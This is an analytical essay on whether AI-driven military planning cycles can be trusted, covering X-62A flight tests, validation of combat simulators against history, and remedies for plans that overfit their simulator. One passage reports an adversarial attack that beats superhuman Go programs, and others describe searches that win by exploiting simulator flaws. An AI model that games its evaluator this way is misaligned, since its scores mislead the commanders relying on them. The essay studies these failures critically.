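A military test pilot wrote in *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (May 2025) that the X-62A's tests did not yet include real sensors, contested environments or uncooperative adversaries. The Air Force began to address the lack of sensors in April 2026, when an AI used live data from an infrared pod to find and intercept another aircraft. D'Urso (2026) counts 27 intercepts in eight flights in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*, and Ryan (2026) identifies the target as a T-38 training jet in *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*. Using live sensor data is a real advance on giving the AI perfect information. But the count of intercepts doesn't show how many attempts failed, and reaching an intercept position is easier than beating a pilot who is fighting back.

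Lockheed Martin tested a missile-evasion AI on the same aircraft and announced in February 2026 that more than 100 test points had demonstrated "robust sim-to-real transfer". The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) quotes the claim but does not measure the remaining gap between simulation and flight. The company trained the AI on billions of simulated missions, then used its behaviour in flight to correct the simulation and updated the AI within hours. This is good engineering, but the later flights therefore tested a simulator that the earlier flights had already corrected.

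| Test | Opponent | What was real | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaDogfight final, 2020 | Human in a simulator | The human pilot | AI won 5–0 |
| X-62A, December 2022 | Simulated aircraft | The AI's aircraft | "Some differences" from simulation |
| X-62A, September 2023 | Piloted F-16 | Both aircraft | Win count withheld |
| X-62A, May 2024 | Piloted F-16 | Both aircraft | "Roughly an even fight" |
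| Missile evasion, announced February 2026 | Missile scenario | The AI's aircraft | Over 100 test points |
| X-62A, April 2026 | T-38 | Both aircraft and the infrared sensor | 27 intercepts |

In July, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI was also flying an F-16 from the standard fleet, converted with a kit that leaves the jet's core software unchanged. This should allow many more tests. James Valpiani, the programme manager, said that "many hard questions remain" about how combat AI will perform and whether people can trust it in the confusion of modern war.

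### Why one aircraft is the easier case

DARPA chose dogfighting partly because it is "a closed-world problem", as Tim Grayson, one of its office directors, put it in 2020. Lift, drag, thrust and gravity determine how the aircraft can move, and engineers can measure these forces for a particular jet. The five fights in AlphaDogfight took ten minutes in total, so a team can repeat an engagement many times. Instruments record what the real jet does, so engineers can see where the simulator was wrong and correct it before the next flight.

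A campaign lasts for weeks or months and happens once. Its result depends on supply, weather, morale and the decisions of thousands of people who have incomplete or false information. No equation predicts whether a tired battalion will hold a village. Most combat models include some rule for when units are forced to stop attacking or defending, but *Breakpoints in U.S. Army Doctrine*, from the Dupuy Institute, which studies historical combat data, identifies only two studies since 1954 of why this happens.

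The data are also much harder to get. *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026) reports that even for air combat, real data are scarce, expensive and often classified. In *From Abstraction to Reality* (2025), which sets out DARPA's plans for improving transfer from simulation to reality, Noorani, Serlin and colleagues acknowledge that most current techniques fall short when robots and vehicles face unforeseen, complex situations.

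The X-62A flights are good evidence that simulator training can produce useful behaviour when the physics is well understood and engineers can correct the AI between flights, but a staff planning an invasion has neither advantage.

### What it takes to validate a combat model

The Pentagon's Instruction 5000.61 separates three tasks in assessing models. *Verification* checks that the software does what its designers intended. *Validation* determines how accurately the model represents the real world for its intended use. *Accreditation* is the official decision that the model is acceptable for a specific purpose.

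The plan–simulate–revise cycle uses the simulator for a different purpose. A simulator may be good enough for comparing three plans that officers have written but unsuitable for searching through ten thousand, because the larger search is far more likely to hit a rare flaw in the simulator. Accreditation for staff wargames therefore shouldn't automatically cover an automated cycle that uses the same software.

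A model can pass some checks and fail others. *The Expected Results Method for Data Verification* (Monday, 2015) lists factors that make a simulation credible, including whether it represents the key elements of the battlefield, whether the software implements them accurately, and whether the input data are right. For example, a convoy simulator that leaves out engine noise would fail the first check even if its data on moonlight were perfect.

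To compare the model fairly with history, analysts would give it the forces and positions at the start of a battle, fix all its settings, and run it many times. They would then check whether the real outcome falls within the spread of simulated ones, and repeat the test on battles that nobody had used to adjust the model.

Analysts have complained for decades that this kind of work is neglected. The Dupuy Institute's *Wargaming Multi-Domain Battle* (2017) recounts that a RAND researcher called in 1975 for a major shift of talent from building models to collecting evidence. In 1980, GAO wrote that scientific understanding of conventional forces' effectiveness was "in a relatively primitive state".

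The best-known critique, *The Base of Sand Problem* (Davis and Blumenthal, 1991), argued that many of the Pentagon's combat models lacked a sound foundation. Analysts seldom verified or evaluated the models well, and there was confusion about what the models assumed. The department was enthusiastic about connecting models and running wargames across networks, but showed far too little interest in whether the models' content was valid. The paper called this approach "fatally flawed". It drew on a 1989 workshop whose participants had all built and used military models.

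They proposed an Office of Military Science to sponsor historical research, model comparisons and better methods of evaluation. They did not want it to certify models centrally, because a model's suitability depends on the study that uses it. They also had doubts about the word "validation", which can suggest more precision and certainty than military science can offer. In their view, people should use combat models mainly to explore possibilities and to communicate what they know and how uncertain they are, and less as "answer machines". A cycle that returns the highest-scoring plan uses the simulator as an answer machine.

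The critique is 35 years old, so it isn't direct evidence about today's simulators. But faster computers don't supply the missing evidence about how people behave in battle, and the argument has continued. In *Paradigm-Level Issues in M&S*, Davis (2010) urged modellers to take uncertainty seriously from the outset and noted that this went against common practice. In December 2018, three US Army analysts criticised one of the Dupuy Institute's posts on the subject, and the institute replied with seven more, listed in its *Summation of our Validation Posts*. The institute's staff have built databases for validating models, so they stand to gain from demand for such work.

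### Simulations against history

The US Army tested STOCEM, a newer version of one of its campaign models with chance added, on the Ardennes campaign of 1944–45 (the Battle of the Bulge). The standard version, in use since the early 1970s, gave a single outcome for any situation, according to Johnson, Isensee and Allison (1995), in *A stochastic version of the concepts evaluation model (CEM)*. Analysts using it therefore couldn't tell whether a difference from history was due to chance.

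*Ardennes Campaign Simulation* (Bauman, 1996) gave the simulated armies their historical positions, strengths and reinforcements, which researchers had taken from archives. Bauman compared front-line movement, losses of major weapons and casualties with the historical record, and calculated how much the simulated results varied by chance. The model tended to produce more movement, weapon losses and casualties than the real campaign had.

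A planning cycle that used such a model would probably overrate plans that depend on a rapid advance. It might also overestimate the losses from fighting, and it is hard to predict which error would affect the chosen plan more.

Bauman suggested investigating several changes to the model, including slowing attackers after a long, rapid advance and making an attacker with a large advantage less deadly to enemy armour. These corrections are plausible, but a model adjusted to fit the Ardennes campaign needs to be tested against a different one.

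The 1991 Gulf War was a harder test because forecasters had to make their predictions before they knew the result. The Dupuy Institute cites a Brookings Institution paper by Joshua Epstein, subtitled "What Price Victory?", and an article by the political scientist John Mearsheimer arguing that the United States could win decisively. Many published forecasts put American casualties in the thousands or tens of thousands, but enemy action killed or wounded about 600 Americans.

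Some of these forecasts came from models and others from judgement, so their failure doesn't measure the error of any one simulator. Many Iraqi units surrendered or left their positions instead of fighting, and the point at which units stop fighting is what researchers have studied least. A model in which the Iraqis kept fighting could have used the correct range for every tank gun and still greatly overestimated the losses.

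David Rowland, a British operational analyst, found another reason why simulated battles can be too bloody. He compared field trials, in which soldiers fired harmless lasers at each other, with records of real battles. In *The Stress of Battle* (2006), he concluded that weapons were several times less effective in battle than in trials, largely because of how people behave in real danger. A simulator that takes its hit rates from trials will therefore exaggerate losses unless someone lowers those rates.

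The correction may itself come from a model. US Army analysts have used one simulation to convert laboratory kill probabilities into figures for battle conditions, then fed those figures into larger campaign models. An error in the first simulation would therefore carry over into the campaign models.

The war in Ukraine could provide newer tests, for example of how much ammunition an army uses. The Army used combat models partly to estimate how many shells a future war would require, according to The Dupuy Institute's *Let's talk about artillery shells*, so the Ardennes database recorded each division's daily ammunition use. A fair test would need forecasts recorded before the fighting and reliable figures from two governments that have reasons to hide their losses.

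### Why matching one battle proves little

Analysts can often match a model to a past battle by adjusting its inputs, and different adjustments can fit equally well. Suppose the attackers lost 20 tanks. An analyst could reproduce that loss, on average, by assuming that the defenders fired 200 shots with a 10% chance each of destroying a tank, or 400 shots with a 5% chance each.

A staff then considers a new plan that would give the defenders time for only 200 shots. The first model still predicts 20 losses, while the second predicts 10. If the cycle runs on the second model, it will favour this plan, and the model's match with history doesn't show whether that choice is right. RAND compared models with different levels of detail by running them on the same hypothetical battles. Such a comparison can reveal a disagreement between models but can't settle it.

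Chance also makes it hard to check a simulator against real operations. Suppose that a simulator gives a convoy plan an 80% chance of success when its real chance is 50%. One convoy getting through is very weak evidence for the simulator's figure, because it is only 1.6 times as likely at 80% as at 50%. A staff could instead accept the 80% figure only if at least 12 of 16 convoys get through. A plan would pass that test about 80% of the time if its true success rate were 80%, but only about 4% of the time if it were 50%. Invasions are too rare for such a test, though supply convoys might run often enough.

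A single campaign produces many numbers, such as each division's daily movement and losses. These help, but they aren't independent tests, because one spell of bad weather or one fuel shortage can affect every division at once.

The most serious limitation for planning is that each side carried out only one plan. The cycle depends on the simulator ranking plans correctly, but nobody knows how the Ardennes campaign would have gone if the Germans had attacked elsewhere. A simulator could reproduce the real campaign closely and still rank the alternatives badly.

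Searching for higher-scoring plans makes this worse because the search moves away from familiar plans. If the highest-scoring plan uses drones in a way that no army has tried, the simulator's good match with tank battles in 1944 is little evidence that it scored that plan correctly.

Historical tests are still worth doing because a large mismatch is informative, even when a match isn't. Bauman's comparison identified specific parts of the Army's model to investigate, which running more simulated campaigns would not have done.

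### When the damage report comes from the same system

Once an operation begins, a staff can compare the simulator's forecast with results, as Deep Green's designers intended. But the comparison works only if somebody observes the results independently. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, warn that effects on the ground may reach commanders through the same data systems that informed the decision. The system then infers the outcome instead of observing it, and commanders may judge success by whether its outputs agree. The essay argues this without measurements, but the mechanism is easy to demonstrate.

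Suppose an AI system identifies 100 buildings as ammunition depots, but only 70 are. Aircraft attack all 100 and destroy 90, including 63 real depots. If the damage report takes its labels from the original target list, it will record 90 destroyed depots, which is 27 too many, even though the satellite pictures of the rubble are accurate.

If engineers then use these reports to correct the simulator, it will predict that such an attack destroys 90% of its targets. Its forecasts will closely match later reports because both contain the same mistake, and the match will look like validation. Further strikes won't reduce the error. Only a source that doesn't depend on the target list, such as people who visit the sites, could reveal it. In a live exercise, by contrast, the organisers know what every target really is.

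Missing reports can also bias the feedback. A convoy that loses its radios may send nothing, and if the software leaves it out of the average, the plan may look safer than it was. Suppose 20 convoys set out, and 12 report arriving, 3 report turning back, and 5 are never heard from. The success rate is 80% among those that reported, but could be as low as 60% overall.

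## Ways to keep a plan from fitting the simulator, and how well they work

Reports from the field arrive late and can be biased, so a staff also needs protection that works before anyone carries out the plan. Researchers in machine learning, robotics and finance have long faced searches that fit the simulator or data used to test them, and have developed several remedies. Hardly anyone has tried these on military plans, so most of the numbers on how well they work come from robots, games and share trading.

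### Testing in a held-out simulator

The simplest remedy is to tune the plan in one simulator and then run the finished plan in another. A trick that works only in the first simulator should fail in the second, as happened when the capture-the-flag programs played five unfamiliar opponents.

This test reveals less when the two simulators make the same mistakes. Suppose that in both, the errors vary as much as the real differences between plans (σ = 1 in the earlier model). A plan that scores 40 points above average in the first simulator is then about 20 points better than average in reality. If the two simulators' errors are unrelated, the plan will also score about 20 points above average in the second. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, it will score about 36 points above average. The staff would see a drop of only 4 points and could easily conclude that the first score was accurate.

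Share trading has a good example of a held-out test that was too similar to the original one. *All that Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) studied 888 trading strategies that users of the Quantopian platform had backtested, or simulated on past prices. In the online discussion of the study, the winner of Quantopian's first contest admitted picking shares by searching the web for those that had risen most during the backtest period. The strategy did very well in the contest's one-month test on new prices, while the market was still rising, but did badly when the market turned.

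Military simulators can share assumptions in the same way, for example if analysts take the hit rates for two simulators from the same field trials. SCEPTER's second stage reruns the best plans in trusted simulators, and it has this weakness wherever the fast model is a copy of a trusted one.

The protection also weakens if the staff revises the plan after seeing the second simulator's result, because the plan then starts to fit that simulator too. Machine-learning researchers know this problem well from testing programs on data that the programs haven't seen. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) recommends keeping such data in a "vault" until the very end.

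Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, measured what happens when held-out data is used to choose what goes into a model. They generated 20,000 examples with 10,000 random characteristics each and labelled them by the equivalent of a coin toss, so no program could predict the labels more than 50% of the time. They used half the examples for training and held back the rest. An imaginary analyst then kept only characteristics that seemed to predict the label in both halves and combined 500 of them. The result appeared to be over 63% accurate on the held-out half, although its true accuracy was 50%. The analyst had used the held-out half only to check which characteristics to keep, not for training.

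Their remedy, Thresholdout, limits what the analyst learns from each check. If the training result and the held-out result are close, the analyst learns only that they are close. If they differ, the analyst gets the held-out result with random noise added, which uses up part of a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the analyst gets no more answers. In the coin-toss experiment, Thresholdout prevented the false discovery.

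A staff could copy the idea by having a separate team run the second simulator and report only whether a plan's score stays within, say, five points of its score on the first. This would slow the fitting, but the mathematical guarantee wouldn't fully apply, because it assumes that the held-out data are a random sample of the real world, whereas a second simulator is another set of assumptions about it.

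The alternative is fresh test data for every round, which is expensive. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) gives the number of test cases needed to measure T versions of a program to within ε, with a probability δ of any error larger than that:

versions fixed in advance: ln(2T ÷ δ) ÷ (2ε²)

each version written after seeing the last result: T × ln(2T ÷ δ) ÷ (2ε²)

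For 20 versions, a margin of 5 points and 95% confidence, the first formula gives about 1,340 cases and the second about 26,700. Running a simulator 26,700 times may take little computing time, but fresh runs of the same simulator remove only sampling noise. To get the same protection against simulator error, the staff would need a different simulator for each of the 20 rounds, and no staff has that many.

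Reusing a held-out test often does less damage in practice than the theory allows. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) describes how researchers collected new images to retest programs that had competed for years on the same image-recognition test. The programs' ranking hardly changed. The same was true of contests on the website Kaggle, where thousands of teams could see their public scores. This is encouraging for anyone who has only one held-out simulator. But the researchers had tried to make the new data resemble the old, and a real enemy won't try to behave like the simulated one.

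### Randomised conditions and worst-case scores

A staff with only one simulator can vary the settings it is unsure of, such as how far away a sentry can hear an engine. Roboticists call this domain randomisation. It makes a plan less likely to depend on one setting, and averaging over several settings also reduces the simulation optimisation bias.

The choice of plan then depends on how the staff combines the results. In this invented example, the staff has tried two plans under three assumptions about the patrol:

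| Assumption | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Patrol keeps to its usual route | 90% | 70% |
| Patrol sets out late | 85% | 68% |
| Patrol follows the convoy's tracks | 30% | 65% |
| Average | 68.3% | 67.7% |
| Worst case | 30% | 65% |

A cycle that ranks plans by average would narrowly pick Plan A, while one that ranks them by worst case would pick Plan B by a wide margin. If the first two assumptions are equally likely, Plan A is the better choice only when the chance that the patrol follows the tracks is below about 35%. A staff that has no idea how likely that is therefore has good reason to prefer Plan B.

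Under worst-case scoring, whoever writes the list of assumptions has a lot of influence over which plan ranks first. Suppose someone adds a fourth assumption, that the enemy has a drone over the ridge, under which Plan A succeeds 40% of the time and Plan B 20%. The worst cases are now 30% for Plan A and 20% for Plan B, so Plan A overtakes Plan B. A less strict rule averages the worst half of the results, which gives Plan A 35% and Plan B 42.5%, so Plan B stays ahead. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026), a survey of 232 works, describes a robot-training method called EPOpt that uses a similar average. He and Xu think this caution helps when the real conditions are unknown and failure has serious consequences, but needlessly lowers performance otherwise.

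Experiments on real robots strongly support randomisation. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017) trained a robot arm in simulation to push a puck to a target, varying 95 physical settings during training. Friction in the arm's joints, for instance, ranged from a fifth of its normal value to 20 times normal. When both used the same simple type of network, the policy trained with randomisation succeeded in 8 of 12 trials on the real arm, and the policy trained without it failed in all 10. If the two were equally good, a result this lopsided would occur by chance only about once in 650 times.

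A more advanced policy with a memory of recent events succeeded in 89% of real trials, close to its 91% in simulation. The researchers then trained versions of it with one factor left unvaried:

| Factor left unvaried | Success on the real arm | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 28 |
| Weight of the arm's parts | 64% | 22 |
| Friction of the puck | 48% | 27 |
| Delay between actions | 29% | 17 |
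| Errors in the sensors | 25% | 12 |

The biggest losses came from holding the delay and the sensor errors constant, and both are easy to overlook. The military equivalents would be late orders and wrong reports. A staff that varied only hit rates and truck speeds might miss the settings that matter most.

Testing a policy under varied simulated conditions can also give some warning that it will fail outside the simulator. The puck policy trained without randomisation succeeded in only 51% of simulated trials when the researchers varied the conditions, and it later failed on the real arm. In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026), the policy trained without randomisation was also tested in a simulator without randomisation. It survived 95% of runs in one test, compared with 91% and 94% for two policies trained with randomisation, so there was no warning that it would shake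 violently and fall over at once on the real bicycle.

Randomisation helps much less when real conditions fall outside the range tried. The textbook-style *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) says that randomisation can help if the real system falls within or near that range, but that it guarantees nothing about arbitrary conditions. Randomisation also can't vary a setting that the simulator lacks. For example, if the simulator leaves out engine noise, varying the darkness of the night won't prepare a convoy's plan for that noise. He and Xu describe a four-legged robot for which randomisation alone was not enough. The researchers first had to build a better model of its motors and then randomise what they were still unsure about.

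Making the ranges very wide may lead the search to a plan that is safe in every case but never good. If the assumptions include an enemy who sees everything, the plan with the best worst case may be to leave the trucks in the depot. Wide ranges also weaken the mathematical guarantees. According to *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025), the known upper bound on the performance lost in moving from simulation to reality grows roughly with the cube of the number of candidate simulators, so doubling the number makes the bound more than eight times as loose. The paper studies using real data to narrow the range. Supply convoys might provide such data, but none exists for an invasion that hasn't happened.

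The robotics evidence is also less solid than the number of papers suggests. He and Xu graded one claim about transfer from each of 185 papers. In 78% of them, the comparison isolated the thing that was supposed to help, but only 8% also reported how much the results varied. He and Xu found no independent replications that met their definition.

### A growing population of opponents

Varying the simulator's settings still leaves the enemy following a script. A staff can instead test each plan against a set of opponents and keep adding new ones, including some trained to beat the current plan.

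In the earlier example with two roads, the cycle picked the ridge because it faced only a patrol that watched the valley. If software then trains an opponent to beat the ridge plan, it will produce a patrol that watches the ridge. The ridge plan averages 65% across the two patrols (90% against the first and 40% against the second), so the scouting plan does better, at 70%.

Adding more opponents of the same kind doesn't help. Against nine valley patrols and one ridge patrol, the ridge plan averages 85% and still ranks first, so it makes sense to give extra weight to the hardest opponent. FAMOU both added opponents and gave the hardest one extra weight. In the capture-the-flag study, it won far more games against unseen opponents than the systems that used a fixed set.

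*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* reports an attack on KataGo that needed less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The same strategy beat other superhuman Go programs without further training, and experts could copy it by hand. Versions of KataGo trained against the attack still had the weakness. Strong programs can evidently share a weakness even when different teams build them, so a plan that exploits it could beat a whole population of opponents and the held-out opponent too. Shared habits are even more likely in a population made from a single language model with different prompts.

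An opponent that learns to beat the plan can also win by exploiting the simulator, as the British laboratory's trained enemy could because it never got tired. An expert should therefore check that each winning enemy move is physically possible before the plan has to withstand it. This is probably a better use of the expert's time than reading another high-scoring plan.

### Marking down plans where the simulator is untested

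A worst-case score measures how badly a plan could do under the listed assumptions. Pessimistic methods lower a plan's score wherever the simulator's predictions seem unreliable, which makes the search less likely to choose plans that rely on those predictions. The most direct version would use the simulator's validation record. For example, if the formula for truck speed is based on trials on slopes of up to 10%, any route over a steeper slope would lose points. This requires a list of what analysts have validated, which would be short for combat models.

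As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, use disagreement between simulators as a substitute. At each step, several versions of the simulator with different settings predict what will happen next. The method measures how far the predictions spread out, v, and adds a penalty to the cost of that step, c:

adjusted cost = c + λv

Here the cost counts unsafe events, such as hitting an obstacle, and λ sets how cautious the robot is. The robot must keep its total adjusted cost below a fixed limit. Under the paper's assumptions, a large enough penalty guarantees that the real cost also stays below the limit.

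SPiDR was tested on a fast remote-controlled car, with five real trials per policy, and on a four-legged robot, with ten. Policies trained with plain randomisation stayed within the safety limit in simulation but broke it badly on both real machines, while those trained with SPiDR stayed within it on both. SPiDR hardly slowed the four-legged robot, and the car did its task better than with plain randomisation because it stopped overshooting its target. In the simulated tests, SPiDR needed only eight versions of the simulator and added little computing time.

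Applied to whole plans, the idea might look like this, with invented success rates from four simulators and a penalty of half the standard deviation:

| Plan | Results in four simulators | Average | Standard deviation | Score after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valley road | 95, 90, 40, 35 | 65 | 27.6 | 51 |
| Ridge road | 62, 60, 64, 62 | 62 | 1.4 | 61 |
| Wait behind the ridge | 97, 96, 97, 98 | 97 | 0.7 | 97 |

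The penalty works for the valley road, which scores very high in two simulators and very low in the other two. It does not help with the third plan, which scores well because none of the four simulators includes engine noise. Simulators can agree because they are all right or because they all leave out the same thing, and the method treats both cases as safe. The guarantee in *SPiDR* assumes that the real world is not too far from the simulated ones, which is hard to establish for a war.

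A pessimistic cycle can fail in the opposite way, by rejecting good ideas because they are new. The method from As and colleagues, by their own account, may avoid actions that are safe in reality but uncertain in simulation. A military version would tend to favour plans that resemble old battles, and an enemy who has studied those battles could predict the plans.

### Searching less and discounting the score

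Every remedy so far needs some second way to assess the plan. A staff can also try fewer plans and lower the best plan's reported score to account for how many it tried.

The best evidence on how often a search fits its test too closely comes from the tuning of machine-learning programs. People or software try different settings for these programs and keep whichever give the best result on a set of test data. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, reanalysed seven large collections of such searches. They used further data to check whether each search's final settings were worse than any that had led earlier in the search. They left out the 38.5% of searches in which tuning had made almost no difference. Of the rest, about 60% ended with settings at least as good as any earlier leader, but about 10% ended with settings worse than the ones they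 started with.

The losses behind these averages varied widely. One collection had almost none, while in two others more than half of the searches lost something. The figures come from searches in which the final data resembled the test data, so they mostly reflect sampling noise. A planning cycle also has simulator error, so its losses could be larger.

Some fixes for the noise take little effort. Schneider and colleagues describe an earlier study of 118 datasets in which splitting the data afresh for each candidate improved the final choice. The equivalent in a planning cycle would be to run the simulator with new random numbers in each round. In the same study, setting aside extra data only for the final choice made the results worse, presumably because it left less data for everything else. A staff with three simulators faces a similar trade-off if it holds one back.

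Stopping the search early can also mean missing real improvements, such as FAMOU's jump after 200 rounds. So a limit on the search is easiest to justify when the staff already has a good plan and the critic is suggesting only small changes.

Investors have had to work out how much to discount a strategy's results on past prices. In Wiecki and colleagues' data, a strategy's backtest score explained less than 2.5% of the variation in how it did afterwards, and the gap between backtest and later performance was larger for strategies that users had backtested more. This doesn't prove that testing caused the gap, because people with weak ideas may also test them more. But it fits the account in *How should you discount your backtest PnL?* (Rej, Seager and Bouchaud, 2019), in which a team that gets a disappointing result from a strategy it believes in seldom drops the strategy. Instead, the team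 proposes improvements until the result is acceptable, and part of the gain comes from fitting the noise. An AI critic revising a plan works in much the same way.

According to *In-Sample and Out-of-Sample Sharpe Ratios for Linear Predictive Models* (2025), a common rule of thumb is to cut simulated performance by half. In the S = V + E model, halving a plan's lead is right only if σ = 1. The rule cuts too much if the simulator is more accurate than that and too little if it is less accurate, and the staff can't tell which without some real results. A uniform cut also leaves the ranking of plans unchanged, so it guards against overconfidence but doesn't help the commander choose a better plan.

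A more modest step, which needs no estimate, is for the planning tool to show how many plans it tried next to the winning plan's score. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (2014) proves that a high simulated return is easy to get after trying a fairly small number of investment strategies, and criticizes analysts for rarely reporting how many they tried. With that number, a commander would know to expect a plan labelled "best of 2,000" to fall further short of its score than one labelled "best of three".

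### Expert review, trials and exercises

People can catch mistakes that every simulator shares, as the officers at the Command and General Staff College did when they corrected the missile salvoes. They are worse at this once they have seen the machine's answer. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a game at the US Army War College on 18 July 2025 in which one team used Donovan, a planning assistant from Scale AI. Donovan's first plan looked fine but ignored limits on resources. The players noticed about thirty minutes into the game, and even then one of them deferred to Donovan, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

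In another exercise that month, students had to advise on a Chinese cyber-attack. The lead facilitator noticed that neither the students nor the AI had mentioned Taiwan. Reviewers can therefore miss the same things as the software, particularly if they have been working with it all day. Wilcox and Metcalf want planners to think about a problem before they ask an AI about it, which would also give a staff something independent to compare with the AI's plan. They call their evidence anecdotal, and two games with no comparison group can't show how common either failure is.

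Scale AI's *Agentic Warfare* (2026) proposes that every major US wargame that uses AI compare staffs with and without the tools on planning speed, the quality of courses of action, how well they identify risks, and how they perform under pressure. Scale AI sells such tools and deserves credit for proposing a test they could fail. But the two-page paper doesn't give a sample size or specify who would judge the quality of the plans. If the same simulator that was used to tune the plans also scored them, the results would repeat its errors despite the control group.

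The number of tests needed is large. For a trial with two equal groups, a standard formula for the number in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with AI. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gain. For a gain of 10 points, from 50% to 60%:

n = 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.24) ÷ 0.01 ≈ 385

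So the trial needs about 385 tests in each group, or 770 in total. To detect a rise in the success rate from 80% to 90%, it needs 196 in each group. With only 20 in each group, it could not reliably detect a rise from 50% to anything less than about 88%.

Running 770 two-week exercises like the one that introduced WarMatrix, one after another, would take about thirty years. Short planning problems are far more practical, since 770 of them would take about 244 hours at 19 minutes each, the typical human time in DASH-3. But they measure only the judges' opinion of a plan, because nobody carries it out. Live exercises with small units fall between the two. A brigade could run hundreds of convoys against a human patrol in a year or two, though not hundreds of river crossings.

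The organisers can run fewer tests if they give both groups the same problems, so that neither gets harder ones by chance. If the two groups' results then differ on only 30% of the problems, about 230 pairs are enough. The organisers can also measure something finer than success or failure, such as the number of trucks that arrive. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation takes only about 63 tests in each group. But the finer measure is also a proxy, and it needs the same scrutiny as the simulator's score.

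### The dispute over wargaming as optimisation

Panda and Reddie (2026) think the whole search for a best plan is a mistake. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, published in War on the Rocks, they object to games in which language models play every part. They call it a "category error" to treat wargaming as optimisation, a search for the best response among a defined set of moves. They see a wargame as a way to study how people think under pressure, and a game without people as a source of data about language models. They see many other uses for AI, such as writing scenarios, suggesting enemy responses, and finding patterns in hundreds of pages of notes.

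Panda and Reddie are right about wargames, but the plan–simulate–revise cycle is closer to a simulation, and its users mostly want a good plan, not a study of human judgement. Getting ten trucks past a patrol is at least partly an optimisation problem. Their objection still applies to the simulated opponent, because a person decides whether the patrol turns back at the bridge. It is strongest for nuclear crises, which are their subject, because no two nuclear powers have fought a war with nuclear weapons and so there is nothing to check the simulated opponent against.

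GenWar's makers accept much of this. Kevin Mather told Defense News that "we won't remotely claim that" the AI players are "making optimal decisions" (also published in Military Times as *New lab offers generative AI for defense wargaming*, 2025). He called the results "70% to 80% solutions that are not the answer" but said they speed up human learning. Andrew Mara told Breaking Defense that the value lies in strange outliers and recurring patterns. When those appear, he said, you tell the humans "you really need to think through this."

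Other descriptions of the same tools sound more like optimisation. Johns Hopkins APL's *Generative Wargaming* says that players can identify the most consequential paths and "focus their expertise on refining those options". In AFCEA's account, Kelly Diaz described leaders putting the problem into GenWar Sim to help them reach a final decision, instead of arguing from decades of experience. If a tool can compare dozens of courses of action, people will use it to choose one.

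Using the cycle only to raise questions would remove much of the danger, because a wrong score does little harm if it only starts a discussion. In the convoy example, the plan to wait near the bridge scored 91. Following that plan would put ten parked trucks in the path of a real patrol. Questioning the score would instead lead someone to ask why the simulated patrol always turns back there, which is what the staff needs to find out.

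But the conversations that take place would still depend on what the simulator models. It can flag the patrol's habit because the patrol is in the model, but it can't flag engine noise if the model leaves noise out. After working through forty machine-generated questions, the staff may feel that it has covered everything. The Taiwan exercise went wrong in roughly this way.

Planners may also choose the top-ranked plan anyway. The player who trusted the machine did so after seeing that the plan was flawed. For a tired staff with an hour left and a list of plans scored from 91 down to 54, the top plan is the obvious default, whatever purpose the manual gives for the list. Benjamin Jensen, a wargaming researcher, warned in Military Times that strategic analysis could be reduced to "Here is what an LLM said".

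A stricter version would hide the ranking. People would write the plan, and the software would search for assumptions under which it fails, as a trained opponent does. *Adapt the Doctrine, Not Just the Kit* (Turn Zero, 2026), by the Australian wargamer James Moorhouse, proposes something similar, with many AI runs to explore the options and then a few well-designed human games on the branches that matter. Picking out the worst results would exaggerate the plan's weaknesses instead of its strengths, since the worst of a thousand results is partly bad luck and partly simulator error. This takes staff time and may lead the staff to drop a good plan, but they are less likely to send anyone into an ambush because a plan scored well.

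A fairly cheap trial could settle whether hiding the ranking changes what planners do. Two groups of officers would get the same three plans and the same list of weaknesses, but only one group would see the scores. If a third of the officers without scores and 60% of those with scores would pick the top-ranked plan, the trial would need about 51 officers in each group, by the formula above. To find out whether the scores also led officers to choose worse plans, the organisers would have to include some plans they knew to be overrated, such as the one that stops at the bridge.
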